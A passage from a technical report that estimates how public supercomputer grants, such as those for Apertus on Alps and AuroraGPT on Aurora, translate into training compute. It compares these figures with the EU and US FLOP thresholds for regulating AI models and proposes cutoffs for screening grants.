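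The run occupied at least the 6 million GPU-hours spent on training and at most 8.85 million, the total for 4,096 GPUs over 90 days. Its utilization over all those hours was therefore probably between 20% and 30%. Grant hours usually also cover loading and crashes, so the developers of a similar model should not plan on the full 30%.

### What slowed the run

Early runs on 2,048 GPUs restarted often, and their speed varied widely even with the same settings. Coles and colleagues traced most of the variation to storage and the network.

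Many users' jobs share the file systems on Alps. The Apertus data took up 63 TB in about 2,800 files, and thousands of programs read from them at once. When other users' jobs slowed the disks, the GPUs had to wait for data. The engineers moved the data to solid-state storage, which handles many small reads well, and kept checkpoints on hard disks, which are good enough for long continuous writes. The problem returned when the team trained its 8-billion-parameter model, which processed tokens faster than the 70B model and so read more data per second, even on fewer nodes.

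Short control messages travelled in the same traffic class as ordinary data and got stuck behind it when the network was busy. The GPUs also exchanged results in many small messages. Each exchange has a fixed delay, so the engineers combined the messages into fewer, larger ones.

Long jobs also lost time when a Linux kernel bug, triggered through Nvidia's driver, crashed nodes. Kernel developers had published a fix in 2022, but the newest kernel the centre had validated for Alps still lacked it. Memory also ran out unexpectedly, because the GH200's CPU and GPU share one memory system and Linux sometimes kept copies of recently read files in the GPU's part. The engineers cleared these copies before each job and accepted a node only if at least 90% of its GPU memory was free.

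Some faults that are rare in a small test are almost certain in a big job. In later reinforcement learning work, two programs on one node sometimes picked the same network port at random and failed. The chance was about 0.6% at small scale but 78% on 256 nodes. If each node has an independent 0.6% chance of failure, the chance that at least one of 256 fails is

1 − 0.994^256 ≈ 79%

which suggests that the software was no worse on the large system and simply had more chances to fail. A project that tests its code on a few nodes can therefore miss the faults that will use up its grant.

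| Problem | Fix | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Other users' traffic on shared storage | Training data on solid-state storage | Much steadier speed |
| Control messages delayed by network traffic | A separate traffic class | Shorter delays on a busy network |
| Mismatched versions of network software | One tested set of versions | Stable communication and restarts |
| Kernel bug that crashed nodes | Patch to the Nvidia driver | Far fewer crashes |
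| Faulty compiler library that stopped large jobs from starting | Newer version of the library | No more of these crashes |
| Too much of the power budget going to memory | Setting that shifts power to the GPU's cores | "Measurable" rise in tokens per second |
| Many small messages between GPUs | Fewer, larger messages | Less delay in phases with heavy communication |
| Slow activation function (a simple calculation inside each layer) | Rewritten GPU program | About 20% faster, for that function only |

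Only the last gain has a number, and it applies to a small part of the work. The engineers made many of the changes in the same period, so nobody can say how many GPU-hours each one saved. Their charts of the run on 2,048 GPUs show the combined effect, a mostly steady speed with small, regular dips instead of large swings and frequent restarts.

Even after the fixes, each GPU ran more slowly when more were used at once. The developers ran the same training step on 32 to 4,096 GPUs, and the speed per GPU on 4,096 was 80% of the speed on 32. That implies about 900 tokens per second per GPU on 32 GPUs, or 38% of peak, compared with 31% on 4,096. But training on 32 GPUs would have taken more than 16 years.

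When the 8B Apertus model had trained on about 8 trillion tokens, the developers switched most of its matrix multiplications from BF16 to the faster FP8 format. Speed rose 26%, from 6,960 to 8,790 tokens per second per GPU. Engineers at IBM and Meta had reported gains of up to 50%. After another 300 billion tokens, the model's error rose substantially, so the developers went back to BF16. They later found a model design that trains stably in FP8, but Apertus itself gained almost nothing from the format.

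### Apertus 1.5

The team made the successor models by training the existing 70B model on about 2 trillion more tokens and the 8B model on about 4 trillion more, and added images and audio as tokens. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports the tokens, speed and elapsed time of every logged stage, so the hours here are measured.

The 70B model's three main stages took 734 hours on 2,048 GPUs, or 1.5 million GPU-hours. The architecture formula gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP for its 2.01 trillion tokens. That is 5.6 × 10^17 FLOP per GPU-hour, 16% of peak and less than half the reference figure.

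Part of the shortfall came from slower training. The model trained at 713 tokens per second per GPU in the first stage, close to the original Apertus, but at 562 in the second and 428 in the third. Weighted by tokens, its speed averaged about 23% of peak. The rest of the shortfall was time when the job held GPUs without making progress. Xu and colleagues put this loss at roughly 30% and attribute it to starting jobs, saving and loading checkpoints, and stalls before failures. The 90-day forecast for the first model allowed for a similar loss, one third, so 20% was a realistic estimate for that run.

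The 8B model lost much less time. Its main stages took 225,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 220,000 at the published speeds, and its utilization over all logged hours was 24%. It ran on half as many nodes and has much smaller checkpoints to load. A full checkpoint of the 70B model is about 1.2 TB, nine times the size of the model, because it includes the optimizer state for each parameter. The comparison is rough because the published speeds are averages over the longest uninterrupted job in each stage, and those jobs may have run faster than most.

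Some earlier problems returned in a new form. Restarting from a checkpoint on 256 nodes cut training speed by about a factor of ten, until the centre's engineers traced the cause to a limit in the network software. The team had also moved its training data to a disk system with backups, but the backup process made training speed uneven, so the team moved the data back to solid-state storage.

Xu and colleagues also note that no program on Alps can reach the GPU's nominal peak of 989 TFLOP/s, because the centre limits each GH200 module to 660 watts. The shares of peak reported for Alps therefore make the code look somewhat less efficient than it is. This does not distort the FLOP per GPU-hour, which is the only figure a grant holder needs.

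The logged stages of both models, including extra training on long texts, took about 2 million of the 9 million GPU-hours allocated to the project over its whole duration. The rest went to fine-tuning, evaluation, experiments, stages missing from the logs, and reserved time in which the GPUs were idle. At the reference rate, 9 million GPU-hours would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The logged training of the two models came to about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP in total, a tenth of that.

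On long texts, attention adds a lot to the architecture formula's figure. In the final stage, which used sequences of 262,144 tokens, each token took about three times as many operations as in the main stages. With attention counted, the continued training of the 70B model took about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding the 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP of the original training gives a cumulative total of about 7.8 × 10^24 before fine-tuning.

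### Time limits and queues

Public machines usually limit how long one job can run, so that other users get a turn. For Apertus 70B, the centre extended its limit to 48 hours. Even without failures, 59 days of training would then take 30 jobs. Each job queued the next one as soon as it had started properly. The scheduler signalled each job a few minutes before the limit so that it could save a checkpoint and stop cleanly. The centre also kept spare nodes in the same pool to replace any that failed.

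Handled this way, the limit wastes few GPU-hours. If each restart on 4,096 GPUs took 15 minutes, 30 of them would use about 31,000 GPU-hours, or 0.5% of the 6 million. Crashes waste more because they come without warning. The developers saved a checkpoint every 250 training steps, which is about 24 minutes at full speed on 4,096 GPUs, so a crash destroyed 12 minutes of work on average, plus the time needed to restart.

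Interruptions were much more frequent in the second campaign. The main stages of Apertus 1.5 70B ran as 101 jobs averaging about seven hours each. For roughly two weeks another project needed all of Alps, so Apertus could train only at night and on weekends, at times that changed at short notice. Some of the breaks came from this schedule and some from failures. If the published speeds are typical, about 2.4 hours of the average job produced no training.

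Waiting in a queue delays a project but generally doesn't use its hours, so multiplying the project's duration by its GPU count overstates its training compute. A reservation avoids the wait, but the project is charged for reserved nodes even when they are idle. The reservation for Apertus 1.5 grew from about 150 to 600 nodes, and the reported figure of 2 million GPU-hours excludes the idle time.

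Other delays came from a storm that interrupted the lake-water cooling system during the first campaign, and from the centre having to make room for work competing for the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual supercomputing award. The project took about eight months from intensive preparation to release, compared with three for the 70B model's main run. Some of that time went into data preparation, which used little of the grant. Turning the full dataset into tokens took only about 60 node-hours, although it slowed the shared storage for other users.

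### Runs on other public machines

One published study on LUMI, the Finnish supercomputer with AMD MI250X modules, gives enough detail for the calculation. *Register Always Matters* (2025), which examines how different kinds of web text affect a model, trained 19 models with 1.82 billion parameters each on 100 billion tokens. Each model took about 84 hours on 16 nodes. The paper reports this as 10,752 GPU-hours per model, counting each module's two dies as separate GPUs. LUMI bills by module, so each model used 5,376 GPU-hours in its billing units.

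The architecture formula gives 1.09 × 10^21 FLOP per model, or 2.0 × 10^17 per module-hour. The module's BF16 peak is 1.38 × 10^18 FLOP per hour, so utilization was 15%. Each module-hour yielded about a sixth of the FLOP of a reference GPU-hour.

EuroLLM-22B is a model that covers all 24 official EU languages. Its developers used time from EuroHPC, the EU body that co-funds supercomputers and grants time on them. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) lists 22.6 billion parameters, about 4 trillion tokens and the reference numbers of three EuroHPC grants, but the body of the report does not give GPU-hours. Training took about 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP, above the EU's 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. On H100-class chips, that would be about 430,000 GPU-hours at the reference rate, 520,000 at the rate of the original Apertus run and 970,000 at the rate of Apertus 1.5 70B. Only the developers or the computing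 centre could say which is closest.

*Mapping the Schedule x Bit-Width Boundary in Sub-100M Quantisation-Aware Training* (2026) reports training runs on MareNostrum 5, a EuroHPC machine in Barcelona with H100s. The models have 3 to 100 million parameters, and each was trained for 9,000 steps on four GPUs. The largest took about 25 minutes, or 1.7 GPU-hours. The paper gives a batch of 65,536 tokens, but it is unclear whether this is the total for a step or the amount one GPU processes at a time, with each GPU processing two such batches per step. Utilization would be 6% on the first reading and 48% on the second.

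Under either reading, the 100-million-parameter model got four times as many FLOP from each GPU-hour as the 3-million-parameter one, because it does 33 times as much arithmetic per token but took only about eight times as long. Projects that train many tiny models can fall far below the reference figure on any machine.

| Run | Machine and chip | Parameters | Tokens | GPU-hours | FLOP per GPU-hour | Share of BF16 peak |
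|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B, training time only | Alps, GH200 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6 million | 1.05 × 10^18 | 30% |
| Apertus 70B, 90-day forecast | Alps, GH200 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 8.85 million | 7.1 × 10^17 | 20% |
| Apertus 1.5 70B, main stages | Alps, GH200 | 70 billion | 2.0 trillion | 1.5 million | 5.6 × 10^17 | 16% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, main stages | Alps, GH200 | 8 billion | 4.0 trillion | 225,000 | 8.5 × 10^17 | 24% |
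| *Register Always Matters*, one model | LUMI, MI250X module | 1.82 billion | 100 billion | 5,376 | 2.0 × 10^17 | 15% |
| Largest quantisation test model | MareNostrum 5, H100 | 100 million | 0.6 or 4.7 billion | 1.7 | 2.1 × 10^17 or 1.7 × 10^18 | 6% or 48% |
| EuroLLM-22B | EuroHPC grants | 22.6 billion | 4 trillion | Not given | Unknown | Unknown |

### Public machines and commercial clusters

The public runs in the table did worse than the large runs on private clusters, but the gap depends on which hours are compared. DeepSeek's total for V3 appears to come from its training speed, so it covers about the same kind of time as the 6 million GPU-hours for Apertus 70B. On those hours, DeepSeek reached 35% of the BF16 peak using FP8, and Apertus reached 30% without it. Over calendar time that included crashes, Olmo 3 32B reached 30%, and the comparable figures for the 70B models on Alps are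 20% for the forecast and 16% for Apertus 1.5.

Sharing a machine with other users explains some of this, since other jobs slowed the storage and interrupted the schedule, but probably not all of it. *Democratizing AI* (2025), which tested training software on Perlmutter, Frontier and Alps, found that speed varied significantly from run to run on Perlmutter and Alps even when the researchers had reserved the entire machine. They suspected network congestion or a slow file system. Private clusters have failures too, with 466 interruptions in 54 days at Meta, and the private Beam run reached only 18% of peak on newer chips.

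Four of the seven rows come from one organisation on one machine, so they don't show whether the results are due to public computing in general or to Alps, its power limit or a team training its first model of this size. The gap between the two Apertus 70B campaigns is as large as the gap between the first campaign and DeepSeek. LUMI's 15% could be due to AMD's chips, their software, the small model or untuned settings. Model size alone is an unlikely cause, because a 1.7-billion-parameter model on GH200s reached 36%. The table has no runs from Frontier, Aurora or two other EuroHPC machines, Leonardo in Italy and JUPITER in Germany. Frontier has the same AMD modules as LUMI, so 15% is a possible starting estimate there, but a single small run is weak evidence about a machine with more than three times as many nodes.

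The sample probably also over-represents runs that went well. A cautious plan for a large run on a shared machine with H100-class chips would assume 5.6 × 10^17 to 1.05 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour charged. A grant of 5 million GPU-hours would then yield 2.8 × 10^24 to 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with 6.2 × 10^24 by the reference conversion.

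## How many GPU-hours does it take to reach each line?

On H100-class chips at 35% of their BF16 peak, training reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 80,000 GPU-hours, 10^25 after about 8 million and 10^26 after about 80 million. The A100 needs about three times as many hours as the H100, and the newest chips need fewer than half as many. These are central estimates, so two projects with identical grants of 8 million H100-hours could finish on opposite sides of the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

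### Turning the formula around

To go from a legal threshold back to machine time, turn the hardware formula around and divide the threshold by the operations that one GPU performs in an hour:

GPU-hours = C / (3,600 × H × U)

For an H100-class GPU at 35% utilization, the EU's systemic-risk threshold takes

10^25 / (3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.35) ≈ 8 million GPU-hours

The EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold takes 8 million GPU-hours, or 2 million node-hours on a machine with four GPUs per node. The 10^23 threshold takes a hundredth of this, or 80,000 GPU-hours and 20,000 node-hours. The US states' 10^26 threshold takes ten times as much as the EU's, or 80 million GPU-hours and 20 million node-hours.

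| Utilization, H100-class GPU | GPU-hours to 10^23 | GPU-hours to 10^25 | GPU-hours to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56,000 | 5.6 million | 56 million |
| 35% | 80,000 | 8.0 million | 80 million |
| 20% | 140,000 | 14 million | 140 million |

The GPU-hours needed are inversely proportional to utilization, so a drop in utilization adds more hours than an equal rise saves. Reaching 10^25 FLOP takes 2.4 million fewer GPU-hours at 50% utilization than at 35%, but 6 million more at 20%.

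Quite small models can reach the lowest threshold. The European Commission based it on eight models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, and estimated that each took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The model with the fewest parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 104,000 reference GPU-hours.

### The same lines on other chips

The next table repeats the calculation at 35% of each chip's BF16 peak.

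| Accelerator | GPU-hours to 10^23 | GPU-hours to 10^25 | GPU-hours to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 254,000 | 25.4 million | 254 million |
| AMD MI250X, whole module | 207,000 | 20.7 million | 207 million |
| Intel Max 1550 | 95,000 | 9.5 million | 95 million |
| AMD MI300A | 81,000 | 8.1 million | 81 million |
| Nvidia H100 (SXM) or GH200 | 80,000 | 8.0 million | 80 million |
| Nvidia Blackwell or Blackwell Ultra, one GPU | 32,000 | 3.2 million | 32 million |
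| AMD MI355X | 32,000 | 3.2 million | 32 million |

The table below converts these figures to node-hours, using the most common number of GPUs per node in public machines, or the manufacturer's standard number for the newest chips.

| Accelerator | Accelerators per node | Node-hours to 10^23 | Node-hours to 10^25 | Node-hours to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4 | 64,000 | 6.4 million | 64 million |
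| AMD MI250X | 4 modules | 52,000 | 5.2 million | 52 million |
| Intel Max 1550 | 6 | 16,000 | 1.6 million | 16 million |
| AMD MI300A | 4 | 20,000 | 2.0 million | 20 million |
| Nvidia H100 or GH200 | 4 | 20,000 | 2.0 million | 20 million |
| Nvidia Blackwell or Blackwell Ultra | 4 | 7,900 | 790,000 | 7.9 million |
| AMD MI355X | 8 | 3,900 | 390,000 | 3.9 million |

Nvidia sells H100 servers with four or eight GPUs. Reaching 10^25 FLOP takes 2 million node-hours with four-GPU nodes, or 1 million with eight-GPU nodes. For the MI250X, node-hours are the safer unit because the GPU-hour figure doubles to 41 million if a centre counts each die as a GPU, while the node-hour figure stays the same.

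Tom's Hardware's *Intel Fires Up Xeon Max CPUs, GPUs To Rival AMD, Nvidia* lists a version of the H100 with slower memory and a BF16 peak of 756 TFLOP/s. At 35% of that peak, 10^25 FLOP takes 10.5 million GPU-hours.

A utilization of 35% is probably too high for MI250X and Blackwell. The one documented run on MI250X modules reached 15%, and at that rate 10^25 FLOP takes 48 million module-hours, or 12 million node-hours. On Blackwell, at a more cautious 20–25%, 10^25 FLOP takes 4.4 to 5.6 million GPU-hours.

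When a grant includes several kinds of chip, the fraction of the threshold it covers is the sum of the fractions each kind covers. For example, if a project has 3 million H100-hours and 10 million A100-hours, the H100-hours cover 3 / 8.0, or 37%, of 10^25 FLOP, and the A100-hours cover 10 / 25.4, or 39%. Together they cover about 77% if the project uses all of them on one model. The European Commission suggests averaging the chips' peak rates, weighted by the number of each, which gives the same result when all the chips run for the same length of time.

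### The floor

No run can exceed its chips' peak rate, so setting U to 1 gives the fewest hours that could reach a threshold. At the H100's BF16 peak, 10^25 FLOP takes 2.8 million GPU-hours. FP8 doubles the peak rate, which halves the minimum to 1.4 million. Nvidia lists no faster floating-point format for the H100, so a grant of 1 million H100-hours cannot take a new model past 10^25 FLOP.

Blackwell chips and the MI355X also have 4-bit formats, which make the minimum GPU-hours needed to reach each line much lower still. SemiAnalysis gives a dense 4-bit peak of 10,000 TFLOP/s for one GPU of a GB200, four times its BF16 peak.

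| Accelerator | Floor for 10^25 at BF16 peak, GPU-hours | Floor in the chip's fastest floating-point format |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 8.9 million | Same |
| AMD MI250X, whole module | 7.3 million | Same |
| Intel Max 1550 | 3.3 million | Same |
| AMD MI300A | 2.8 million | 1.4 million (FP8) |
| Nvidia H100 or GH200 | 2.8 million | 1.4 million (FP8) |
| Nvidia Blackwell (GB200) | 1.1 million | 280,000 (4-bit) |
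| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | 1.1 million | 190,000 (4-bit) |
| AMD MI355X | 1.1 million | 280,000 (4-bit) |

The floors for 10^23 are a hundredth of these, and those for 10^26 are ten times as high. All are in hours used on the machine, which can exceed the hours awarded. On Perlmutter, for example, the floor of 8.9 million A100-hours is 2.2 million node-hours, but NERSC deducts only half the hours that large jobs use in its regular queue, so an award of 1.1 million node-hours could be enough. The floors also assume that training starts from scratch. A project that continues training an existing model may need far fewer hours, because the operations already used to train that model can count toward the total.

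### Sorting grants into bands

A reviewer at a computing centre needs only two cutoffs to screen for awards that could take a model past 10^25 FLOP. The reviewer does nothing about awards below the lower cutoff and presumes that awards above the upper one can reach the threshold unless the holder shows otherwise. For awards in between, the reviewer asks about the chip, the number format and the planned model.

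The cutoffs affect how often a reviewer makes two kinds of error. A miss is a grant that takes a model past the threshold without the reviewer asking about it. A false alarm is a grant that the reviewer flags but that falls short of the threshold. The ten runs behind the 35% figure give a rough estimate of how often each happens. The table shows how many of those runs would have passed 10^25 FLOP with a given number of H100-hours, at the share of peak each run reached.

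| H100-class GPU-hours | Utilization needed to reach 10^25 | Runs out of ten that would have passed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 million | 100% of the FP8 peak | 0 |
| 2.8 million | 100% of the BF16 peak | 0 |
| 5.6 million | 50% | 1 |
| 8 million | 35% | 4, with 2 more within about 2% |
| 10 million | 28% | 8 |
| 14 million | 20% | 10, one of them barely |

With a lower cutoff of 5.6 million hours, the reviewer would miss one run in ten among grants just below it. With a cutoff of 8 million, the reviewer would miss four to six in ten. With a cutoff of 1.4 million, the reviewer would miss no runs on these chips, but would have to query grants that could reach the line only by running at almost their full FP8 speed. DeepSeek-V3 reached only 17% of its FP8 peak. A cutoff of 2.8 million is a sensible compromise, because a run with fewer hours could reach the line only by exceeding half the FP8 peak.

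The risk at the upper cutoff is false alarms. At 5.6 million hours, nine of the ten runs would have fallen short, so the presumption would usually be wrong for grants near the cutoff. At 8 million, four would have fallen clearly short. At 14 million, none would have, although Apertus 1.5 70B, which ran at 16% of peak on a shared machine, would have reached only about 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The table probably understates false alarms on public machines, because most of the ten runs are private and some are very efficient.

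A miss can do more harm than a false alarm, which takes a few emails and perhaps an hour of the holder's time. A miss can leave a research group unaware that it had two weeks to notify the Commission and that it has to meet security and testing duties. This favours a low lower cutoff. The upper cutoff matters less, because holders of grants between the two cutoffs get questions anyway and the presumption only changes who has to do the arithmetic. On H100-class chips, 2.8 million and 8 million GPU-hours are reasonable cutoffs.

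The reviewer should first ask whether the project trains a language model or another general-purpose model at all. If it does, the three questions can move a grant a long way. Take one of 4 million GPU-hours:

- If the chips are H100s and the run uses BF16, reaching 10^25 FLOP would take 70% of peak, more than any of the published runs achieved. If they are Blackwell GPUs, the same grant yields 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP at 35%, or 7 to 9 × 10^24 at 20–25%.
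- FP8 makes the H100 case closer. If it speeds up the run by half, the holder needs only the equivalent of 47% in BF16, which one of the ten runs exceeded.
- A plan for a model like Apertus 70B comes to about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold whatever the chip. On H100s it would also need 44% of peak, so the hours are more likely to run out than the model is to pass the threshold.

The model plan is the most useful of the three answers because it doesn't depend on utilization, but it is also the most likely to change after the award.

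The same method gives cutoffs of 28,000 and 80,000 H100-hours for the 10^23 threshold, and 28 million and 80 million for 10^26. Language-model projects are often as large as the 10^23 cutoffs, so a centre would learn more by asking every such project whether it plans to release its model than by relying on those cutoffs.

### How many GPUs a run needs at once

A grant with enough GPU-hours can still fall short of a threshold if the holder cannot use enough GPUs at once. The number of GPUs needed is the GPU-hours divided by the length of the run in hours. Ninety days is 2,160 hours, so using 8 million GPU-hours in 90 days takes about 3,700 H100-class GPUs running continuously, and 80 million takes about 37,000.

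| Length of run | GPUs for 10^23 | GPUs for 10^25 | GPUs for 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 110 | 11,100 | 111,000 |
| 90 days | 37 | 3,700 | 37,000 |
| 180 days | 19 | 1,900 | 19,000 |
| One year | 9 | 920 | 9,200 |

These figures assume 35% utilization at every size. In practice the short runs need somewhat more GPU-hours, because speed per GPU falls as the number of GPUs grows, as it did for Apertus 70B.

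Developers could use fewer GPUs by training for longer. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, but runs much longer than a year are unlikely under current conditions. Its most aggressive scenario, which assumes fast progress in hardware and algorithms, caps them at six months. A year is therefore a generous limit, and it sets a second floor, this one on the number of GPUs. Even at 100% of the BF16 peak, a project needs about 320 H100-class GPUs for a whole year to reach 10^25 FLOP. A project that can never hold more than 200 at once cannot reach 10^25 FLOP in BF16 within that limit, however large its total award.

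Limits on job size can make the higher lines take years to reach. Aurora's queue for long jobs allows 1 to 16 nodes per job for up to seven days, according to ALCF, the Argonne centre that runs the machine. Sixteen nodes hold 96 GPUs. At 35% utilization, a project that trained one model on 16 nodes through an unbroken chain of these jobs would pass 10^23 FLOP after about 41 days and reach 8.9 × 10^23 after a year. Reaching 10^25 would take more than 11 years, or almost four years at full BF16 peak.

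Aurora's main queue accepts jobs from 256 nodes up to the whole machine, but limits them to 12, 18 or 24 hours depending on size. A large run can exceed these limits by chaining jobs, as Apertus 70B did on Alps. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in 90 days takes about 4,400 of Aurora's Intel GPUs, or 730 nodes. Jobs of that size can last 12 hours, so the run would need 180 consecutive jobs. With 2,000 nodes the limit is 24 hours, and the run would need 33 jobs.

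The waits between jobs are a bigger problem. If each job waits in the queue as long as it runs, a run that needs 90 days of computing takes 180 days, and finishing it in 90 takes twice as many GPUs. ALCF gives larger jobs higher priority, and projects can ask for a reservation at least five business days ahead. A reviewer judging whether a large run is feasible should therefore ask whether the project has a reservation.

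Unlike a chain of large jobs, many small independent jobs cannot add up to one ordinary training run. If a project spreads 8 million GPU-hours over 1,000 independent jobs, each gets 8,000 GPU-hours, or about 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the Commission's lowest threshold. The GPUs in an ordinary training run exchange results at every step, which for Apertus 70B means every few seconds. Independent jobs start whenever the scheduler finds room, perhaps days apart, and have no shared model to update. According to Epoch AI, Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters, but clusters training a single model have to work in step. Small jobs can still count toward one model's total in other ways. If the holder merges separately trained models into one, the European Commission adds up the compute behind all of them, and small jobs can also generate synthetic data that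 counts toward a larger model's total.

### How the errors combine

Suppose a centre with both A100s and H100s announces a grant of "8 million GPU-hours" and gives no other details. Three things are unknown: the chip, the number format and the utilization. The H100's BF16 peak is 3.2 times the A100's. FP8 might make an H100 run 1.5 times as fast, and utilization can vary from 20% to 50%, a factor of 2.5. If every unknown goes the same way, the factors multiply:

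3.2 × 1.5 × 2.5 ≈ 12

The lowest estimate, A100s at 20%, is 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the highest, H100s in FP8 at the equivalent of 50% in BF16, is 2.1 × 10^25. Their geometric mean is 6.2 × 10^24, a factor of about 3.4 from either end.

All three errors are unlikely to be at their extremes together. If they are independent, a fairer range comes from expressing each as a factor above or below the middle (the square roots of the three factors, or 1.78, 1.22 and 1.58) and combining their logarithms as the sides of a right-angled box:

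exp(√((ln 1.78)² + (ln 1.22)² + (ln 1.58)²)) ≈ 2.1

The estimate is then 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP, give or take a factor of 2.1, or roughly 2.9 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25. The method is only approximate here because the chip is one type or the other and the errors aren't fully independent. For example, an A100 has no FP8 circuits. Identifying the chip would improve the estimate far more than better statistics would.

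| What the reviewer knows about the 8 million GPU-hours | Lowest, FLOP | Highest, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 1.8 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| A100 | 1.8 × 10^24 | 4.5 × 10^24 |
| H100 | 5.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| H100 in BF16 | 5.7 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| H100 in BF16, with 30–40% measured in a test run | 8.5 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

Eight million A100-hours can't reach 10^25 FLOP, which takes at least 8.9 million. With 8 million H100-hours, the range of possible training FLOP still includes 10^25 even after the reviewer has learned the number format and seen a test run, so the reviewer needs the plan for the model to tell whether training would reach that line.

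Epoch AI grades the estimates in its database in a similar way. It aims for a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of 3 of a "Confident" estimate, a factor of 10 of a "Likely" one and a factor of 31 of a "Speculative" one. An estimate stays "Confident" if only the utilization is a guess, but uncertainty about the format or the chip can lower it to "Likely". A "Confident" estimate of 10^25 FLOP covers a range from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25.

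The Commission allows providers a much tighter margin of 30% either way. An estimate from hours that assumes 35% utilization stays within that margin only if the true utilization is between 24.5% and 45.5%. The 20–50% range is wider than that, so a grant holder close to a threshold needs a measured training speed or a count of the model's operations.

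## Which public grants and machines come near the lines?

A few public awards are large enough to take a model past 10^25 FLOP, the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Most of them are on Aurora, Argonne's machine with Intel GPUs, and only one of the Aurora awards is for training language models. At 35% utilization, the largest award comes to about a fifth of 10^26, the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. Several public machines could pass 10^26 within a year, but only if one project had the whole machine for months.

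The conversions below assume 35% of each chip's BF16 peak, with 20–50% as the range, unless the text gives another figure.

### The largest awards in the United States

The US Department of Energy (DOE) gives out time on its biggest open machines mainly through two yearly competitions. INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment) allocates 60% of the available time on Frontier, Aurora and Polaris, an older Argonne machine with four A100s per node. For 2026, INCITE (2025) chose 75 projects from 143 proposals requesting a total of more than 141 million node-hours. The ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) allocates 10–30% of the time on each machine, according to DOE Office of Science's *Proposal Submission Information*. In 2025, DOE gave 56 ALCC projects more than 38 million node-hours, an average of about 680,000 each.

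The table converts the largest awards in the project fact sheets from INCITE (2026), one large award from DOE Office of Science's *ALCC Factsheets 2025* (2025), and some smaller INCITE awards for training AI models. GPU-hours count each MI250X module as one GPU.

| Project | Hours as awarded | GPU-hours | FLOP at 35% (range at 20–50%) | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuroraGPT, language models for science | 3 million Aurora, 75,000 Polaris node-hours | 18.3 million | 1.9 × 10^25 (1.1–2.7 × 10^25) | 191% | 19% |
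| Muon physics (ALCC) | 2 million Aurora, 2 million Frontier | 20 million | 1.7 × 10^25 (0.95–2.4 × 10^25) | 165% | 17% |
| Supernova simulations | 2.45 million Aurora, 400,000 Polaris | 16.3 million | 1.6 × 10^25 (0.92–2.3 × 10^25) | 162% | 16% |
| Quark and lepton physics | 2 million Aurora, 1 million Frontier | 16 million | 1.5 × 10^25 (0.84–2.1 × 10^25) | 146% | 15% |
| Drug design for RNA targets | 1.3 million Aurora | 7.8 million | 8.2 × 10^24 (0.47–1.2 × 10^25) | 82% | 8% |
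| Foundation models for materials | 1 million Aurora | 6 million | 6.3 × 10^24 (3.6–9.1 × 10^24) | 63% | 6% |
| Simulated micromachines | 1.4 million Frontier | 5.6 million | 2.7 × 10^24 (1.5–3.9 × 10^24) | 27% | 3% |
| Genome language models | 400,000 Aurora | 2.4 million | 2.5 × 10^24 (1.4–3.6 × 10^24) | 25% | 3% |
| Clinical language models | 700,000 Frontier, 100,000 Aurora | 3.4 million | 2.0 × 10^24 (1.1–2.8 × 10^24) | 20% | 2% |
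| Language model for biological networks | 750,000 Frontier | 3 million | 1.4 × 10^24 (0.83–2.1 × 10^24) | 14% | 1% |

Aurora dominates the top of the table because one of its nodes can do 3.3 times as much BF16 arithmetic in an hour as a Frontier node. Reaching 10^25 FLOP takes 1.6 million node-hours on Aurora and 5.2 million on Frontier. The largest Frontier award for 2026 is 1.4 million node-hours. For 2025, ALCF lists an award of 3 million node-hours at Oak Ridge for the supernova project, which comes to 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The project would have needed 60% utilization to reach 10^25.

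Three of the four awards above 10^25 FLOP are for physics simulations. These projects don't train a general-purpose model, and much of their arithmetic is probably in 64-bit numbers, so only the fourth award is relevant to a training threshold.

### AuroraGPT

Rick Stevens of Argonne and the University of Chicago leads AuroraGPT, which INCITE describes as a pilot project to develop methods for training foundation models for science. The team plans models of 8 billion to 400 billion or more parameters, trained on general text, code and scientific data. Argonne National Laboratory lists an award of 770,000 Aurora node-hours for 2025, almost four times the previous year's grant.

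The 2026 award contains 18 million GPU-hours on Aurora's Intel Max 1550s, and its 75,000 Polaris node-hours add less than 1% to the FLOP. The Aurora hours alone could reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP at an average utilization of 18.4%, which is below the usual range. This is the only language-model award in the table that passes the threshold at every assumed utilization from 20% to 50%.

This margin is uncertain because developers have published hardly any efficiency figures for large training runs on Intel's chip. The best documented run on another maker's GPUs in a public machine, on LUMI, reached 15%. At that rate, AuroraGPT's award would yield 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP, short of the threshold. At 35% of the Intel chips' lower base-clock peak, it would yield about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

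The model plan matters at least as much as the speed. With the architecture formula, a model passes 10^25 FLOP after the following number of training tokens:

| Parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP | Tokens that AuroraGPT's whole award could pay for at 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 208 trillion | 400 trillion |
| 70 billion | 24 trillion | 45 trillion |
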